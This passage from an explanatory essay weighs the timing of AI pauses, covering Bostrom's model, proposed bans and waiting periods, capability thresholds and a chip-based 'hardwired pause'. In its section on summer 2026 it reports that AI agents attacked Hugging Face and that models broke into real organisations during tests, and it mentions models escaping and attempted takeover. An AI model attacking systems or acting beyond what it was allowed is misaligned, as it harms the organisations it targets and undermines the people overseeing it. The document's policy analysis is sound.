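If preparation alone raised the chance of a later pause to 50%, saving all six months would cut the risk by 6 points, more than any plan in the table. Whether Christiano's slowdown is necessary therefore depends partly on timing. If the verification tools take two years to build and AI research accelerates sharply after one, the tools won't be ready in time without a slowdown.

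### A short pause at the end

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that the best plan is often to develop very capable AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. A better surgeon may become available, but the patient could die while waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might reverse ageing and cure the diseases that cause most of these deaths.

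In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x is below about 97%. This only compares launching now with never launching. If safety research is reducing x, waiting is worthwhile for as long as it saves more people from AI than die of other causes in the meantime.

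A rough calculation shows how quickly research must reduce the risk from AI to justify a pause. Bostrom assumes a constant yearly risk of death, which is 2.5% if people have 40 years left to live. If the risk from AI is 20%, four fifths of the people who die during a one-year pause would have survived the launch, so the pause is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by about 2 percentage points. But about 170,000 people die each day, which is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. At that rate, a cut of about 0.6 points would be enough, so a short pause is easier to justify than it is at the constant 2.5% rate.

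Bostrom finds that the best delay before launch is usually less than ten years, and often much less. The best delay is short when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. It is longest when research moves at a pace between these extremes. In his model, it is best never to launch if the initial risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it.

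These results count only the interests of people alive today. In a forum post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he originally also planned to analyse the timing that would minimise existential risk, and that the best timing overall depends on factors he left out. Giving weight to future generations can justify a much longer wait, because extinction would prevent all of them from existing, while a delay would mostly harm people alive now. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays could be best on that view.

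Saving the pause for the end also relies heavily on somebody being able to stop. A company would have to leave its most valuable product unused while rivals caught up. The danger would continue during the pause, since someone could steal the finished model or it could escape. Bostrom accepts that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

### Bans, waiting periods and thresholds

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who supported the British shutdown power, calls on governments to ban superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". A warning shot is a poor trigger for action because it has to be harmful enough to persuade governments but mild enough to leave them able to respond, and there is no guarantee that such an incident will come before one that leaves them unable to.

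US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ban that governments could enforce forever would remove the need to choose when to pause, but if it would last only a year or two, its supporters still have to decide whether to use it now or save it for later.

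In his essay of 30 November, Amodei rejects a general pause but wants the law to slow development during what he calls "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes his proposals. For the first 60 to 90 days after developing a much more capable model, a company could not use it to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei does not specify the thresholds.

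Like Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, the 90-day wait would slow development more as AI research sped up. It would lengthen a one-year development cycle by a quarter at most, but if AI cut the cycle to one month, the wait could make it four times as long. Most of the slowing would come later, when it might be worth more, and nobody would have to declare an emergency first. But a company might avoid the rule by improving its models in steps too small to count as "much more capable". Unless the agency extended it, the wait would also end without anyone having to show that the model is safe.

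thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Amodei's worry about authoritarian states seems to be an objection to pausing without China, and wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. His other objections would apply even then. An answer would show whether he thinks a joint pause is impossible or just undesirable.

*People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on the same day, proposes limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people could still monitor the model. In effect, the proposal would hold a pause in reserve at each threshold,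 since a developer that failed the test would have to stop there.

OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). A model could therefore become more dangerous without appearing to approach a threshold.

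Faisal also notes that OpenAI gives no figure for the first threshold, no timetable and no means of enforcement, and does not mention governments. Without enforcement, the proposal depends on rivals agreeing to stop at the same point. Rodriguez reports that since 2025 OpenAI's own safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

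### Chips that cannot train new models

A promise to pause later is easy to break. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", which would change the chips AI companies use so that the promise would be much harder to break. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan to the magazine Nautilus.

Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models. They would make "inference-only" chips instead, which run existing models efficiently but lack some of the operations needed for training. People could keep using the AI they already had. Governments would register the existing training chips and check that nobody was training frontier models on them, then phase them out as the new chips arrived. The pause might last about ten years.

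The plan relies on how few companies can make advanced chips. One Dutch firm, ASML, supplies all the most advanced machines for printing them, and it gets its mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. Cheating on a useful scale would also be hard to hide. Fithian estimates that training Astra took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months.

The main weakness of saving a pause for later is that nobody may stop when the time comes. A hardwired pause would help with this because, once the training chips were gone, a government that changed its mind would have to rebuild its stock before it could race again, and other countries would probably notice. *AI breakout time*, a forum post, proposes an enforceable pause based on a similar idea. Breakout time is how long a country that stopped complying would need to build what an agreement forbids. The post cites the nuclear deal with Iran as a precedent,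 though that deal collapsed for political reasons.

This approach would make it harder to change course. If the main safety problems were solved in the third year, the world could not quickly resume training. If an approved model turned out to have a serious flaw, it might be impossible to train a replacement on the chips available. The problem would be worst for chips with one model's weights built into them, an option the researchers discuss in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Some safety research also requires training. The researchers suggest keeping training chips in "scientific preserves" under international control, but more preserves would leave more chips open to misuse.

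The plan can't be a quick response to an emergency because making the new chips and replacing the old ones would take time. Governments would have to start well before they were sure they needed the pause. They would also have to keep watching for cheats as training became more efficient. If the number of chips needed to match Astra halved every year, it would fall from 100,000 to about 3,000 in five years and 100 in ten. A cheat would have to go well beyond Astra to gain much, but this decline shows why the researchers say the length of the pause depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

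The plan also assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can check on the other. Fithian and Holliday do not claim that the two countries want this now. Holliday says the hardest part may be political willingness, and thinks an American pause might get China interested.

### What governments did after the summer of 2026

Most plans to save a pause for later assume that people will recognise a crisis and respond. The incidents of summer 2026 were a small test of that assumption. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during tests. In September, the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development.

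Neither the US nor the Chinese government agreed to slow down. *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that President Trump dismissed the risks, said existing laws already prohibited dangerous technologies, and insisted that the United States stay ahead of China. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Talk of a pause also drove down share prices on the first trading day after Amodei's call, with Nvidia falling 3%, Intel 6%, and SoftBank, an OpenAI shareholder, 11%.

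Governments did take smaller steps. Amodei notes that the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and signed an accord that encourages companies to admit outside evaluators. The British government rejected a shutdown power but sought powers to inspect and test. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* says that concern about cybersecurity moved Trump over the summer from a hands-off approach to limiting the release of models. These measures concern information and access, while the pauses in training came from the companies themselves.

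This counts against the idea that a warning shot will lead governments to impose a pause. It is weaker evidence about a much larger crisis, because Hugging Face stopped the July attack with its own defences and most people noticed no difference in their lives. Holliday thinks policymakers' views could change rapidly if attacks crippled critical infrastructure. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a forum essay, similarly argues that political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world.

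Self-interest could also lead governments to pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two competing states. When the risk of catastrophe is high enough, a state in the model chooses to pause even if its rival keeps racing. At lower levels of risk, both may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will take advantage of it. In practice, the choice depends on how large each government believes the risk to be, and the summer's incidents did not settle that question. Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called such fears totally unfounded.

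Even in a serious crisis, it may be hard to tell whether AI is the cause. Nautilus describes a few days in which air traffic control, banking and communications networks failed in several countries. People feared that AI-powered cyberattacks were responsible, but Holliday says that in some cases they are left unsure. A government that cannot tell whether AI caused a failure has little basis for ordering a pause, and AI companies have a strong incentive to suggest another cause.

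A crisis could also produce the wrong response. Fist and colleagues worry that a backlash against AI will lead to badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. Such a ban could deprive hospitals and businesses of useful AI while companies went on training more dangerous models in the data centres they already had.
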